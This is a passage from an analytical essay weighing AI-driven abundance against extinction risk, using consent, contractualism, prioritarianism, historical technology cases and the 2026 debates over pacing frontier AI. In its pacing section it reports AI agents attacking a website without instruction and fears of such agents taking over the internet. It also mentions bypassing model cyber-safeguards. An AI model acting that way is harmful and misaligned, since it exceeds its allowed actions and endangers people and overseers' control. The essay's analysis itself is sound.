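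This is good advice for most technologies. Delaying a useful drug can cause deaths, just as approving a dangerous one can, but the victims of delay are harder to identify and get less attention. Econlib's *The Proactionary Principle* (2007) praises More for seeing this, and argues that people today are rich only because some places and times allowed drastic change. But all those earlier changes left survivors to enjoy the results, so they provide little evidence about a change that might leave none.

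More's rules also conflict when the danger is extinction. One rule, quoted in a later post on *The Proactionary Principle*, gives known and proven threats priority over hypothetical ones, which favours treating today's diseases over preventing an AI takeover. But More also gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, and extinction is irreversible. The principle would need some way to weigh certainty against permanence. More's talk of probability and magnitude suggests using expected value, which would lead back to the calculations in the earlier steps.

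Which principle people prefer may depend on whether they stand to gain or bear the risk. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) gives the example of fossil fuels. The companies gain from acting sooner and do not bear the full cost of contamination, while people whose water is at risk would rather wait for more certainty. An AI developer differs from a polluter because extinction would kill the developer too, which is a reason to take some care. But a developer who worries only about her own death ignores the deaths of eight billion other people, and she may also expect unusual wealth or fame if the launch succeeds.

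### Consent

Häggström complained that Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence leaves out consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission even when the operation is very likely to succeed, but a few developers might expose everyone to a risk of death for a benefit that most people never asked for.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a presumption that everyone has a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm by others. Without exceptions, this right would make social life impossible, because even a careful driver endangers pedestrians. Hansson therefore allows fair exchanges of risk. You accept the danger from my driving and I accept the danger from yours, and we are both better off than if neither could drive. His final criterion is that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking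 that works to her advantage.

One point in favour of extinction risk under this test is that the people who create it also bear it. But a farmer in Niger cannot impose comparable risks on a laboratory in California, so it is hard to call this an exchange. The system must also benefit each person, not only people on average. Suppose a technology made nine-tenths of humanity 55 times richer and did nothing for the rest. The average gain would be enormous, but the remaining tenth would risk death for no benefit, and by Hansson's test that would be wrong however small the risk.

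The usual remedy is compensation. Airports pay for soundproofing, and chemical companies carry insurance. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so it would have to come before the launch. A developer could, for example, give everyone a legal claim to part of the future profits.

*A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis* (2007), by Hélène Hermansson and Hansson, distinguishes the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide about it. Two of its questions are whether the people exposed have enough information and whether the decision-makers profit from other people's exposure. Both give cause for suspicion about dangerous AI, because its developers know more about it than the public does and stand to profit from it. Neither fact shows that the risk is too high, but together they are a good reason not to leave the decision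 to the developers.

### Two replies about consent

The first reply is that refusing to launch also kills people who did not consent. This follows from Bostrom's point that everyone will die without superintelligence too. People who are old or gravely ill might say yes to a launch, and a ban would override their choice.

A sick person's rights have limits. A patient may choose a dangerous operation for herself, but she has no right to one that would kill everybody in the hospital if it failed. This is a better answer than the common one, that killing is worse than letting die. That distinction helps less than it seems to, because a government that bans a technology stops others from attempting a rescue, which goes further than failing to rescue people itself.

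Bostrom could reply that everybody in the hospital is dying too. Perhaps most of them would agree to the operation if someone explained the odds. But that is a reason to ask them, and some have little to gain by hurrying. A healthy 20-year-old could wait several decades for a safer version, while an 80-year-old probably could not.

The second reply is that giving everyone a veto would block almost everything. One person could stop a vaccine programme, a power station or any aircraft that might fall on her house. She could also veto the decision to do without them. Hansson accepts this, so his test requires a fair system rather than unanimous agreement.

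Elections and courts usually stand in for individual consent. People accept many risks that they voted against, partly because they had a vote and could win next time. This works less well for a risk of extinction. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would leave out most of the people at risk. Children have the most years to lose and cannot vote. And if the decision went wrong, no later vote could reverse it. Consent by vote still has some value, but these problems suggest that a risk to everyone needs much wider agreement than an ordinary law does.

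### Many small gains against one death

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gives another reason to distrust totals. On his view, called *contractualism*, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person can object only on their own behalf, so small complaints from many people cannot combine to outweigh a serious complaint from one.

In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician is trapped under equipment in a television station during a World Cup match and is receiving painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they should do so however many millions are watching, because each viewer would lose only a few minutes of football and no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as the technician's.

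Applied to abundance, this means we cannot add up small improvements in already comfortable lives to justify someone's death. Gains to the very poor still count, because they can also be matters of life and death.

Someone exposed to a risk of death has a weaker complaint than someone facing certain death, but contractualists disagree about how much weaker. If they ignored probability, they would have to forbid air travel, because someone killed by a falling plane has a far stronger complaint than someone who misses a holiday. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), argues that we should look at each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, and discount harms by their probability.

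On Frick's approach, a very poor person could have the stronger complaint. Suppose a launch carries a 5 percent risk of extinction but, if it succeeds, cuts a particular child's chance of dying before the age of five from 10 percent to 1 percent. Overall, the child's chance of surviving to five rises from 90 to about 94 percent. A healthy adult in a rich country, who would almost certainly have survived those years without the launch, now has about a 95 percent chance. The child gains about four points and the adult loses about five, which is close enough that the child's poverty might reasonably decide the matter in favour of the launch.

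But the child could also survive with vaccines, food and clean water, and paying for these would be a much smaller burden on the adult than a one-in-twenty chance of death. Both could prefer that to a launch. The child's complaint is therefore a very good argument for sharing existing wealth, and an argument for the launch only if that wealth will not be shared. This resembles the earlier dispute between possibilists and actualists, except that here the person who refuses to share cannot easily use the child's need to justify the risk.

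### Rich and poor under the same risk

The same level of risk can be a good gamble for one person and a bad one for another. Jones says that poor people are more willing to gamble, and he applies this to low-income Americans as well as to the poorest countries.

His formula for the machine with an off switch shows how far apart rich and poor could be. The figures below apply it to different levels of consumption, again with growth of 10 percent a year and stagnation as the alternative.

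| Yearly consumption | Highest acceptable yearly risk, γ = 1 | Highest acceptable yearly risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| $40,000 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $80,000 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| $400,000 | 1.2% | 0.14% |

If γ is 2 and the yearly risk is 1 percent, only people who consume less than about $63,000 a year should want the machine switched on. Most AI researchers are well paid, so on these figures they should be among the more reluctant, unless they expect a larger share of the gains than others.

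The table stops at $20,000 because the formula with γ at 2 undervalues life at low incomes. Citing the economist Sherwin Rosen, Jones notes that a year of life cannot be worth less than the year's consumption, since a person has to be alive to consume anything. The formula breaks this rule below about $11,400 a year. Under the rule, even the poorest person should not accept a yearly risk above 10 percent for growth of 10 percent.

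The fact that poor people would accept the risk does not by itself entitle others to impose it on them. In 1991 Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed a memo arguing that economic logic favoured moving polluting industries to the poorest countries, where illness and death cost the least in lost earnings. He later said the passage was sarcastic. The reasoning is the same as in the table, and most readers found it appalling because it treats desperation as a reason to expose people to danger instead of a reason to help them. AI is a little different, since the rich would run the same risk as the poor. But a rich person who cites poor people's willingness to take the risk still has to explain why a safer kind of help would not be enough.

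### Priority for the worst off

*Prioritarianism* is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This goes further than the idea that an extra dollar is worth less to people who have more money. Suppose a banker who has lost his wallet needs $100 for a taxi as badly as a poor man needs it for food. A prioritarian would still rather give it to the poor man, because his life is worse overall.

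Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch because it gives more weight to the interests of people who are poor, sick, old or miserable. They have less to lose if superintelligence kills everyone and more to gain if it goes well. The old and sick also have less time to wait for better odds.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have less time to wait, on average, than people in rich countries. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average remaining life expectancy among people alive today is much smaller because poor countries have younger populations, but people in rich countries still have more years ahead of them.

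The argument also depends on what makes a person badly off. Giving priority to people with the fewest years left favours the old, and so speed, while giving it to people who have lived the fewest years favours the young, and so waiting. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example in which two people, aged 10 and 20, will both die at 30, but a single dose of a treatment would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely because she has lived less. He prefers to count total lifespan, which gives the two equal claims. In rich countries this still favours speed somewhat, because most older adults can expect shorter lives overall than today's children, who will benefit from decades of medical progress.

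His argument does not deal with one difficulty. Dying young is one of the worst things that can happen to a person, and extinction would mean that billions die young. Suppose a poor person would die at 50 and a rich person at 80, and both are now 30. If a launch succeeds, both live to 120, and if it fails, both die at once. Without priority for the worse off, a launch raises their combined expected lifespan if the risk of failure is below 61 percent. A prioritarian might instead count a life of L years as √L, so that each extra year matters less to someone who has many. If we apply the square root to each person's expected lifespan, the limit rises slightly, to 62 percent. If we apply it to their actual lifespans, the limit falls to 54 percent, because the two deaths at 30 then carry more weight.

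Bostrom's version is closer to the first method, because it gives extra weight to people who would do badly without a launch. Prioritarians disagree about which method is right. Under the second method, concern for the worst off can be a reason for caution, even though they would gain the most from success.

### Who would own the output

The argument for moving fast to help the poor assumes that they will share in the gains. Joy's essay included Moravec's warning that robot industries might drive up the price of necessities, and more recent economic work gives other reasons to doubt that the poor would benefit automatically.

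Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, machines take over every task that growth depends on. People may keep some less essential work, but their wages settle at what it would cost to have a computer do it, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Workers need not become poorer than they are now, but they would receive almost none of the growth unless they owned some of the machines or a government gave them part of the output.

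In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain why inequality will probably grow if machines can replace workers completely. Until now, machines have needed workers, so building more machines made workers relatively scarce. That raised wages and limited the share of income that went to owners. Without that limit, income goes to whoever owns the machines, and people who start with more capital can pull steadily further ahead. They suggest steep taxes on capital, which countries would have to coordinate because owners could otherwise move their capital abroad.

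Taxes of that kind would mainly help people who live where the capital is. South Korea and Vietnam grew by selling goods their workers could make cheaply. A poor country that owns few machines might lose that route if factories no longer need workers, and it would have little capital of its own to tax. *The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) warns that AI could also put many more governments in the position of those that live on oil revenue, which often neglect their people because they do not depend on the people's work or taxes.

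But great wealth would also make it much cheaper to help the poor. If Americans became 55 times richer, giving $3 a day to everyone in extreme poverty would take about 0.12 percent of their consumption, instead of nearly 7 percent. Rich countries gave roughly 0.3 percent of their national income in foreign aid in 2024, so they could give a smaller share than they do now and still end extreme poverty. This assumes that the money reaches people in countries at war, and that governments keep giving a steady share as they grow richer, which they have no obligation to do.

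The acceptable risk falls considerably if people might not share in the gain. The 30 percent limit for a 55-fold gain under logarithmic utility assumes that a person is sure to receive it. If the person had only a one in two chance of sharing in the gain, and would otherwise get only ordinary growth, the limit would be about 18 percent. If the chance were one in ten, it would be about 4 percent. Anyone who wants the public to accept a risk for the sake of abundance therefore has a strong reason to settle ownership first.

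### What the public says

In a spring 2025 survey of 3,128 American adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 percent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Nine percent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules. The question presents a real trade-off, but rules for data security are very different from a decision about extinction, and slower development sounds like a small sacrifice.

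In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about more powerful AI systems. Sixty-four percent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent wanted it developed as fast as possible. The institute campaigns for limits on such AI, which is a reason for some caution about the survey's wording, although the majority is large.

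People do not seem to act on these opinions when they choose which issues matter most to them. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters put AI among their top two issues. Among those who thought extinction likely, about one in thirteen did so, hardly more than among all voters.

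The title's "don't care" is too strong. A voter may care about extinction and still rank prices and health care higher because they are problems for her now, or because she sees no candidate who would do anything about AI. People also give careless answers to questions about remote disasters. But the poll makes it hard to claim that the public has considered the risk and accepted it.

None of these pollsters asked people to weigh a stated chance of extinction against a stated gain in wealth or years of life. In a useful survey, researchers would vary both numbers, tell some people that everyone would share the gains and others that only the owners would, and ask whether they would want the launch this year or after another decade of safety work. Without such answers, both Häggström's view that most people would refuse the gamble and any claim that they would accept it are guesses.

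## Past decisions, and the present one on AI

Governments and scientists have faced smaller versions of this choice before. Nuclear power, genetic engineering and nanotechnology all came with promises of abundance and warnings of disaster, and enough time has passed to compare those predictions with what happened.

### Nuclear power

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". The blog All Our Yesterdays quotes a longer passage in which he also looked forward to the end of famines and a much longer human lifespan. The historian Thomas Wellock, in *Too Cheap to Meter*, points out that Strauss offered these as personal predictions, just after saying that a serious government body should not make predictions.

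Strauss was right to expect great things of the fuel, since a reactor needs very little of it, but most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the plant. The owners of the two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, expected to spend about $14 billion and spent around $35 billion. Nuclear power now supplies about 9 percent of the world's electricity, and households still pay for the amount of electricity they use. Famines did become much rarer, but mainly because of better crops, fertiliser, trade and relief. Anyone who had accepted a risk in 1954 because of this forecast would have overstated the benefit in two ways, by overestimating what reactors could do and by crediting them with progress that had other causes.

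The danger people feared most from nuclear power was a large release of radiation, which happened at Chernobyl in 1986. In 2005 a group of UN agencies estimated that the accident would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people, and estimates for all of Europe are several times higher. Even so, Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes about 0.03, including deaths from accidents.

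After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months, and the last three in 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) used hourly power plant data to estimate what would have happened without the closures. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, at a cost of about $12 billion a year. Most of that cost came from about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). In the published version (2022), Jarvis and colleagues lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, so the death toll may also be lower. They still concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

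A rough calculation supports them. Japan's government put the cost of Fukushima at about ¥21.5 trillion in 2016, or around €180 billion. If closing the reactors costs €3 billion to €8 billion a year, it pays for itself only by preventing an accident of that size every 22 to 60 years. The world has had two such accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation. At that rate, 17 reactors would have one about every 600 years. Two accidents are too few for a reliable rate, but 600 years is far longer than 60.

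The German decision went wrong at the first step, because the realistic alternative to a reactor was a coal plant that kept running. Had the reactors stayed open, the new wind and solar power that supporters of the closures pointed to could have replaced more coal. Consent was less of a problem because the German parliament approved the closures by 513 votes to 79, although the coal smoke also drifted over neighbouring countries, whose people had no vote.

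### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They hoped the bacteria would make scarce medicines such as human insulin, and some expected crops that could take their own nitrogen from the air. They also feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, then met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment, such as using weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. A few kinds of experiment remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued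 formal rules in 1976.

Later evidence was reassuring. Specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. To test the original fear, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing its rules in 1979, and American regulators approved insulin from bacteria in 1982. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the alarm a mistake. But the moratorium had lasted only seven months, and it was worth waiting that long to find out whether the work was dangerous.

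Asilomar's weak point was consent, because the people who met there mostly wanted to do the experiments, and the people living near their laboratories had no part in the decision. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the work at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents, none of them experts in the field, to study it. After several months of hearings, the panel recommended allowing the research with additional safeguards. The Asilomar participants also left biological weapons out of their discussions, so their precautions covered accidents but not the worst form of misuse. The Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme at the time and used genetic engineering in it.

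### Golden rice

Golden rice, which Joy thought was probably a good thing, is engineered to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its inventors, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, announced it in 2000 as a remedy for vitamin A deficiency, which blinds several hundred thousand children a year and kills many of them. Opponents worried about effects on health, the spread of the genes to other rice, and corporate control of a staple food. Most governments neither banned golden rice nor approved it.

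In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life because of a decade's delay in introducing golden rice. They also calculated that the delay would have been rational only if India's government saw disadvantages in golden rice worth at least $199 million a year. That comes to about $1,400 for each year of life lost, which is a very low value even for a poor country.

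The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover disputed the assumption that golden rice had been ready all that time. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and an improved one with up to 23 times as much appeared only in 2005. Breeders then found that one promising line grew into stunted plants with poor yields, because the new genes had disrupted one of the plant's own. Opponents therefore caused only part of the delay. There were also other remedies for vitamin A deficiency. In the Philippines, the share of young children with the deficiency fell from about 40 percent in 2003 to 15 percent in 2008 without any golden rice, while the government was handing out vitamin capsules and fortifying food. The 1.4 million years are best read as an upper estimate of the harm the opposition did in India.

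Supporters of golden rice made a mistake about consent. A 2012 study reported that the rice gave Chinese schoolchildren plenty of vitamin A, but the journal retracted the study in 2015 because the researchers could not show that the families had given proper consent. An investigation in China had found that parents had not been told the rice was genetically modified.

The Philippines approved golden rice for farming in 2021, and farmers began growing it the next year. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, citing a lack of scientific certainty about the rice's safety, although food regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States had raised no safety concerns. Bangladesh's regulators received an application in 2017 and still had not approved the crop when the Philippine court ruled. The court gave little weight to the harm of going without the rice, and the strict precautionary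 principles that Sunstein criticises treat such harms in the same way.

### Molecular nanotechnology

Neither Drexler's abundance nor the runaway replicators that Joy feared have arrived. No government adopted relinquishment or built assemblers. The United States launched a large nanotechnology programme in 2000, which spent most of its money on new materials, electronics and medicine. The US National Research Council concluded in a 2006 review, *A Matter of Size*, that nobody could yet predict how well Drexler's kind of manufacturing would work. Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in 2004 that such factories would not need free-living replicators.

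The two forecasts failed together because both depended on assemblers, which do not exist. Jones later warned about this kind of correlation. Joy and his critics argued about whether the danger outweighed the benefit, and paid much less attention to whether assemblers would arrive within a few decades. A narrow ban on free-living replicators in 2000 would have prevented almost no benefits so far, but a broad ban on nanotechnology might have prevented large ones, since the lipid particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells are engineered at the same scale.

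### Errors in both directions

Strauss and Drexler expected too much abundance, or expected it too soon, while critics overestimated the danger from reactors, engineered bacteria and rice. These four cases do not show that people usually exaggerate danger, because anyone can choose examples that support the conclusion they started with. A list that included asbestos, leaded petrol and thalidomide would suggest that people are usually too slow to worry.

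The mistakes also differ in whether people can correct them. Germany could still build new reactors and the Philippines could still approve golden rice, though neither could bring back the people who died in the meantime. The scientists at Asilomar could relax their rules because, even if the early experiments had gone badly, people would have survived to learn from them.

The same delay could be justified for a technology that risked extinction. If eight billion people have 40 years left on average, extinction would destroy 320 billion years of life. On Wesseler and Zilberman's figure, India lost as many years of life from a decade without golden rice as the world would lose, in expectation, from a 1-in-230,000 chance of extinction. The delay was a bad decision because golden rice carries no such risk. A technology that carried even that much risk would have to promise India more than golden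 rice did to justify it.

We also cannot learn from history how often gambles with extinction succeed. Suppose humanity had taken ten of them, each with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. It would have had about a 60 percent chance of surviving all ten. If it survived, its historians would have recorded ten successes, just as they would have if the risks had been zero. Past survival is therefore poor evidence that the next gamble is safe.

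The closest precedent comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end all life. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled that he would have preferred defeat by the Nazis to taking such a chance. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had set the acceptable limit at about three in a million, although Hans Bethe, who did the early calculations, denied that anyone had worked out such a probability. Calculations correctly showed that ignition was practically impossible. But in March 1954, when Strauss was in charge of the American nuclear programme, physicists of similar ability overlooked a reaction in the fuel of a hydrogen bomb, and it exploded with about two and a half times the force they expected.

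Compton's limit of three in a million is thousands of times stricter than the limits Jones's models imply, even though the benefit at stake was victory in a world war. His example shows that a person could want something very badly and still refuse to accept more than a minute chance of extinction to get it, though it does not prove that his limit was right.

### What AI companies promise

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. He expected it to prevent or cure most cancers and nearly all infectious diseases, and he thought the human lifespan might double. His best case for poor countries was economic growth of around 20 percent a year. Growth at that rate, shared equally, would lift someone living on $1.50 a day to the extreme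 poverty line in under five years instead of 35. He was less confident about this growth than about the medical advances, because corruption and weak institutions might keep the gains from spreading.

Other company heads have made similar promises. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind talks about "radical abundance". In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "intelligence too cheap to meter" was within reach, an adaptation of Strauss's phrase about electricity. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* lists the goals OpenAI announced in a June 2026 post, including speeding up the economy and giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). In the same post, OpenAI called for an international body that could slow development when necessary.

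### The call for an extra year or two

By the autumn of 2026, Amodei still expected these benefits but now asked companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and create "a world of abundance", but he gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident that summer in which a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked the website Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the entire internet.

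He proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now that models are worth studying, he believes "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's view that safety research achieves most when the dangerous system is nearly or fully built.

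We can estimate how many lives that delay might lose. About 62 million people die each year, or three-quarters of 1 percent of humanity. We make the very generous assumption that AI would have stopped all deaths from the first day. If the risk of extinction starts at 10 percent, a two-year delay then saves lives on balance if it brings the risk below about 8.6 percent. On Bostrom's figures, which assume that 2.5 percent of people die each year, the delay would have to bring the risk below about 5.4 percent. If the delay "greatly" reduced the risk, as Amodei claims, it would easily meet the first condition and probably meet the second. If the benefits arrive gradually, as those of medicines usually do, both conditions are too strict.

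The two-year delay also looks small beside the promised acceleration. If Amodei is right about a century of progress in a decade, a cure that ordinary research would find in 50 years would take five, or seven with the delay. Patients who could have been cured would still die in those two years. Amodei knows this well, because his own father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later.

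### The pauses of 2026

Companies slowed down briefly in 2026. In August, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

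The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. It used part of the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

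Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost laughably inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the time Amodei asked for in September. Amodei's proposed law is therefore consistent with his stated aim, but Anthropic's own promise provides only a fraction of that time.

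Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, adds that nobody outside Anthropic could check the original date for the training run or see when the run begins. The company also released new products on schedule and went public in November, 11 days before Amodei announced the delay. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since it disclosed a delay to investors in a legal filing. Outside evaluators with real access could settle such doubts, and Anthropic has agreed to let some in.

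### Whether the risk is fixed

In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the usual question of whether AI's benefits are worth its risks. He thinks it treats AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, when careful developers and governments can make that chance very small. That is a fair criticism of any calculation that compares building AI now with never building it.

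But someone still has to decide when the risk is small enough. Someone who takes "very small" to mean 3 percent will want to launch at a very different time from someone who takes it to mean three in a million, and Amodei gives no figure. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but not what evidence would persuade it. The writer Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good choices will make the risk small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, says he thinks it would take many years of slower development to reach a very small risk.

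OpenAI has gone further in one respect. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and his colleagues propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. NDTV Profit reports that the company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. This preference would seem to exclude abundance from the decision if companies had to choose between certain control and certain loss of control, but they rarely do. They have to decide what chance of losing control to accept, and OpenAI's promise leaves that question as open as Amodei's "very small" does.

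### The case against slowing down

President Trump answered Amodei that "whoever wins AI wins". According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he accepted that some guardrails were possible, but said critics were warning of things that would not happen. In Garekar (2026), *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he calls the warnings a hoax, and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia dismisses the risks as overblown. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that by November Trump was describing AI as "almost completely good" but with some bad elements that needed careful management.

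Giving up abundance for safety makes sense only if there is some risk of catastrophe. Neither Trump nor Huang has offered an estimate of that risk that could replace those of the AI researchers in Jones's survey, which averaged above 10 percent. The Trump administration has also treated some dangers as real. Garekar reports that in June 2026 it used export laws to ban two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could bypass the models' protections against cyberattacks.

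David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, suspects the companies' motives. He thinks Amodei wants rules that will protect established companies from newer rivals, and he points out that a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face huge compensation claims. He told companies frightened by their own models to slow down without waiting for permission. His suspicion is reasonable, since large companies sometimes welcome rules that small ones cannot afford to follow. But a compulsory wait after each frontier model would mainly slow the leading companies. And a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, which is why OpenAI complains of making safety decisions without knowing what its rivals are doing.

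The argument about China is harder to answer. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that Sacks puts the American lead at six to nine months. If he is right, the United States could wait a few months and remain ahead, but a delay of a year or two would use up the lead unless China slowed down too. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei hopes to lengthen the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and preventing the theft of models. Such measures may make an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which dismissed Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

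Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. Under his plan, the American government would first give up part of its lead, which Trump has repeatedly said he will not do.

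### Growth without the next model

Both sides tend to leave out the subtraction in step one. Amodei writes that failing to build AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or place it in the hands of authoritarian governments, but these are different baselines. If nobody builds powerful AI, people lose whatever it could add to ordinary growth. If China builds it instead, most of the cures and cheap goods could still arrive, and the loss would come mainly from who controls them and how safely they built the technology. Anyone certain that China will build it can therefore give the American programme little credit for abundance. The case for going fast then depends on whether an American victory would be safer and freer, which is a serious question but has little to do with living standards.

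Trump's version is even less of an argument from abundance. Like Kurzweil's warning about economic suicide, it is about one country falling behind its rivals, not about how much the world would gain.

People could keep using today's AI models even if training slowed or paused. OpenAI says its models are already speeding up research and helping to find treatments. Scientists and companies have hardly had time to learn what today's models can do, so medicine and productivity would probably keep improving for some years even if no one trained a stronger one. Only the further benefits of the next models can count in favour of building them quickly. Amodei and Altman can accept this, because they want to slow down rather than stop. Lifland and Häggström rarely make this argument, but they could use it to answer the charge of sacrificing the sick.

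All sides agree that delay does some harm, but they emphasize different harms. Altman says that pacing will be "well worth this cost" and that American competition cannot justify recklessness, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. Trump and Sacks worry mainly about losing ground to China. Amodei worries about that and about patients. None of them has published an estimate of how many lives would be lost in a year of delay or how much risk it would remove, the two figures needed to make the decision.

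### Who has a say

Amodei writes that society "must have a say" in how people use AI, and that slower progress would leave more time for public debate. Altman says that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be. Neither proposes a way for society to say no. Amodei's plan gives the main roles to companies, evaluators and governments, and he rules out stopping as infeasible and undesirable. The public would have some influence over the speed and the rules, but not over whether to take the risk.

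Trump's claim to speak for the public is better in one way, because Americans elected him. But he has also said that the only safeguard the country needs is a strong and smart president, which leaves the public very little to do between elections. Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI, and the administration instead has a voluntary accord with six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and aim to have independent committees of their own boards review their compliance by the end of January. These are useful checks on whether companies keep their promises, but they give no one outside the companies and the White House a say in whether the promises are good enough.

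Häggström sets a much higher standard. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, but no institution can hold such a vote. The nearest substitute would be an agreement among governments that represent most of humanity, which would also provide the cooperation that Lifland's plan needs and Amodei's third step seeks. In November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he would oppose any form of "globalist regulation". On his return he said he and President Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to the L.A. Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026).
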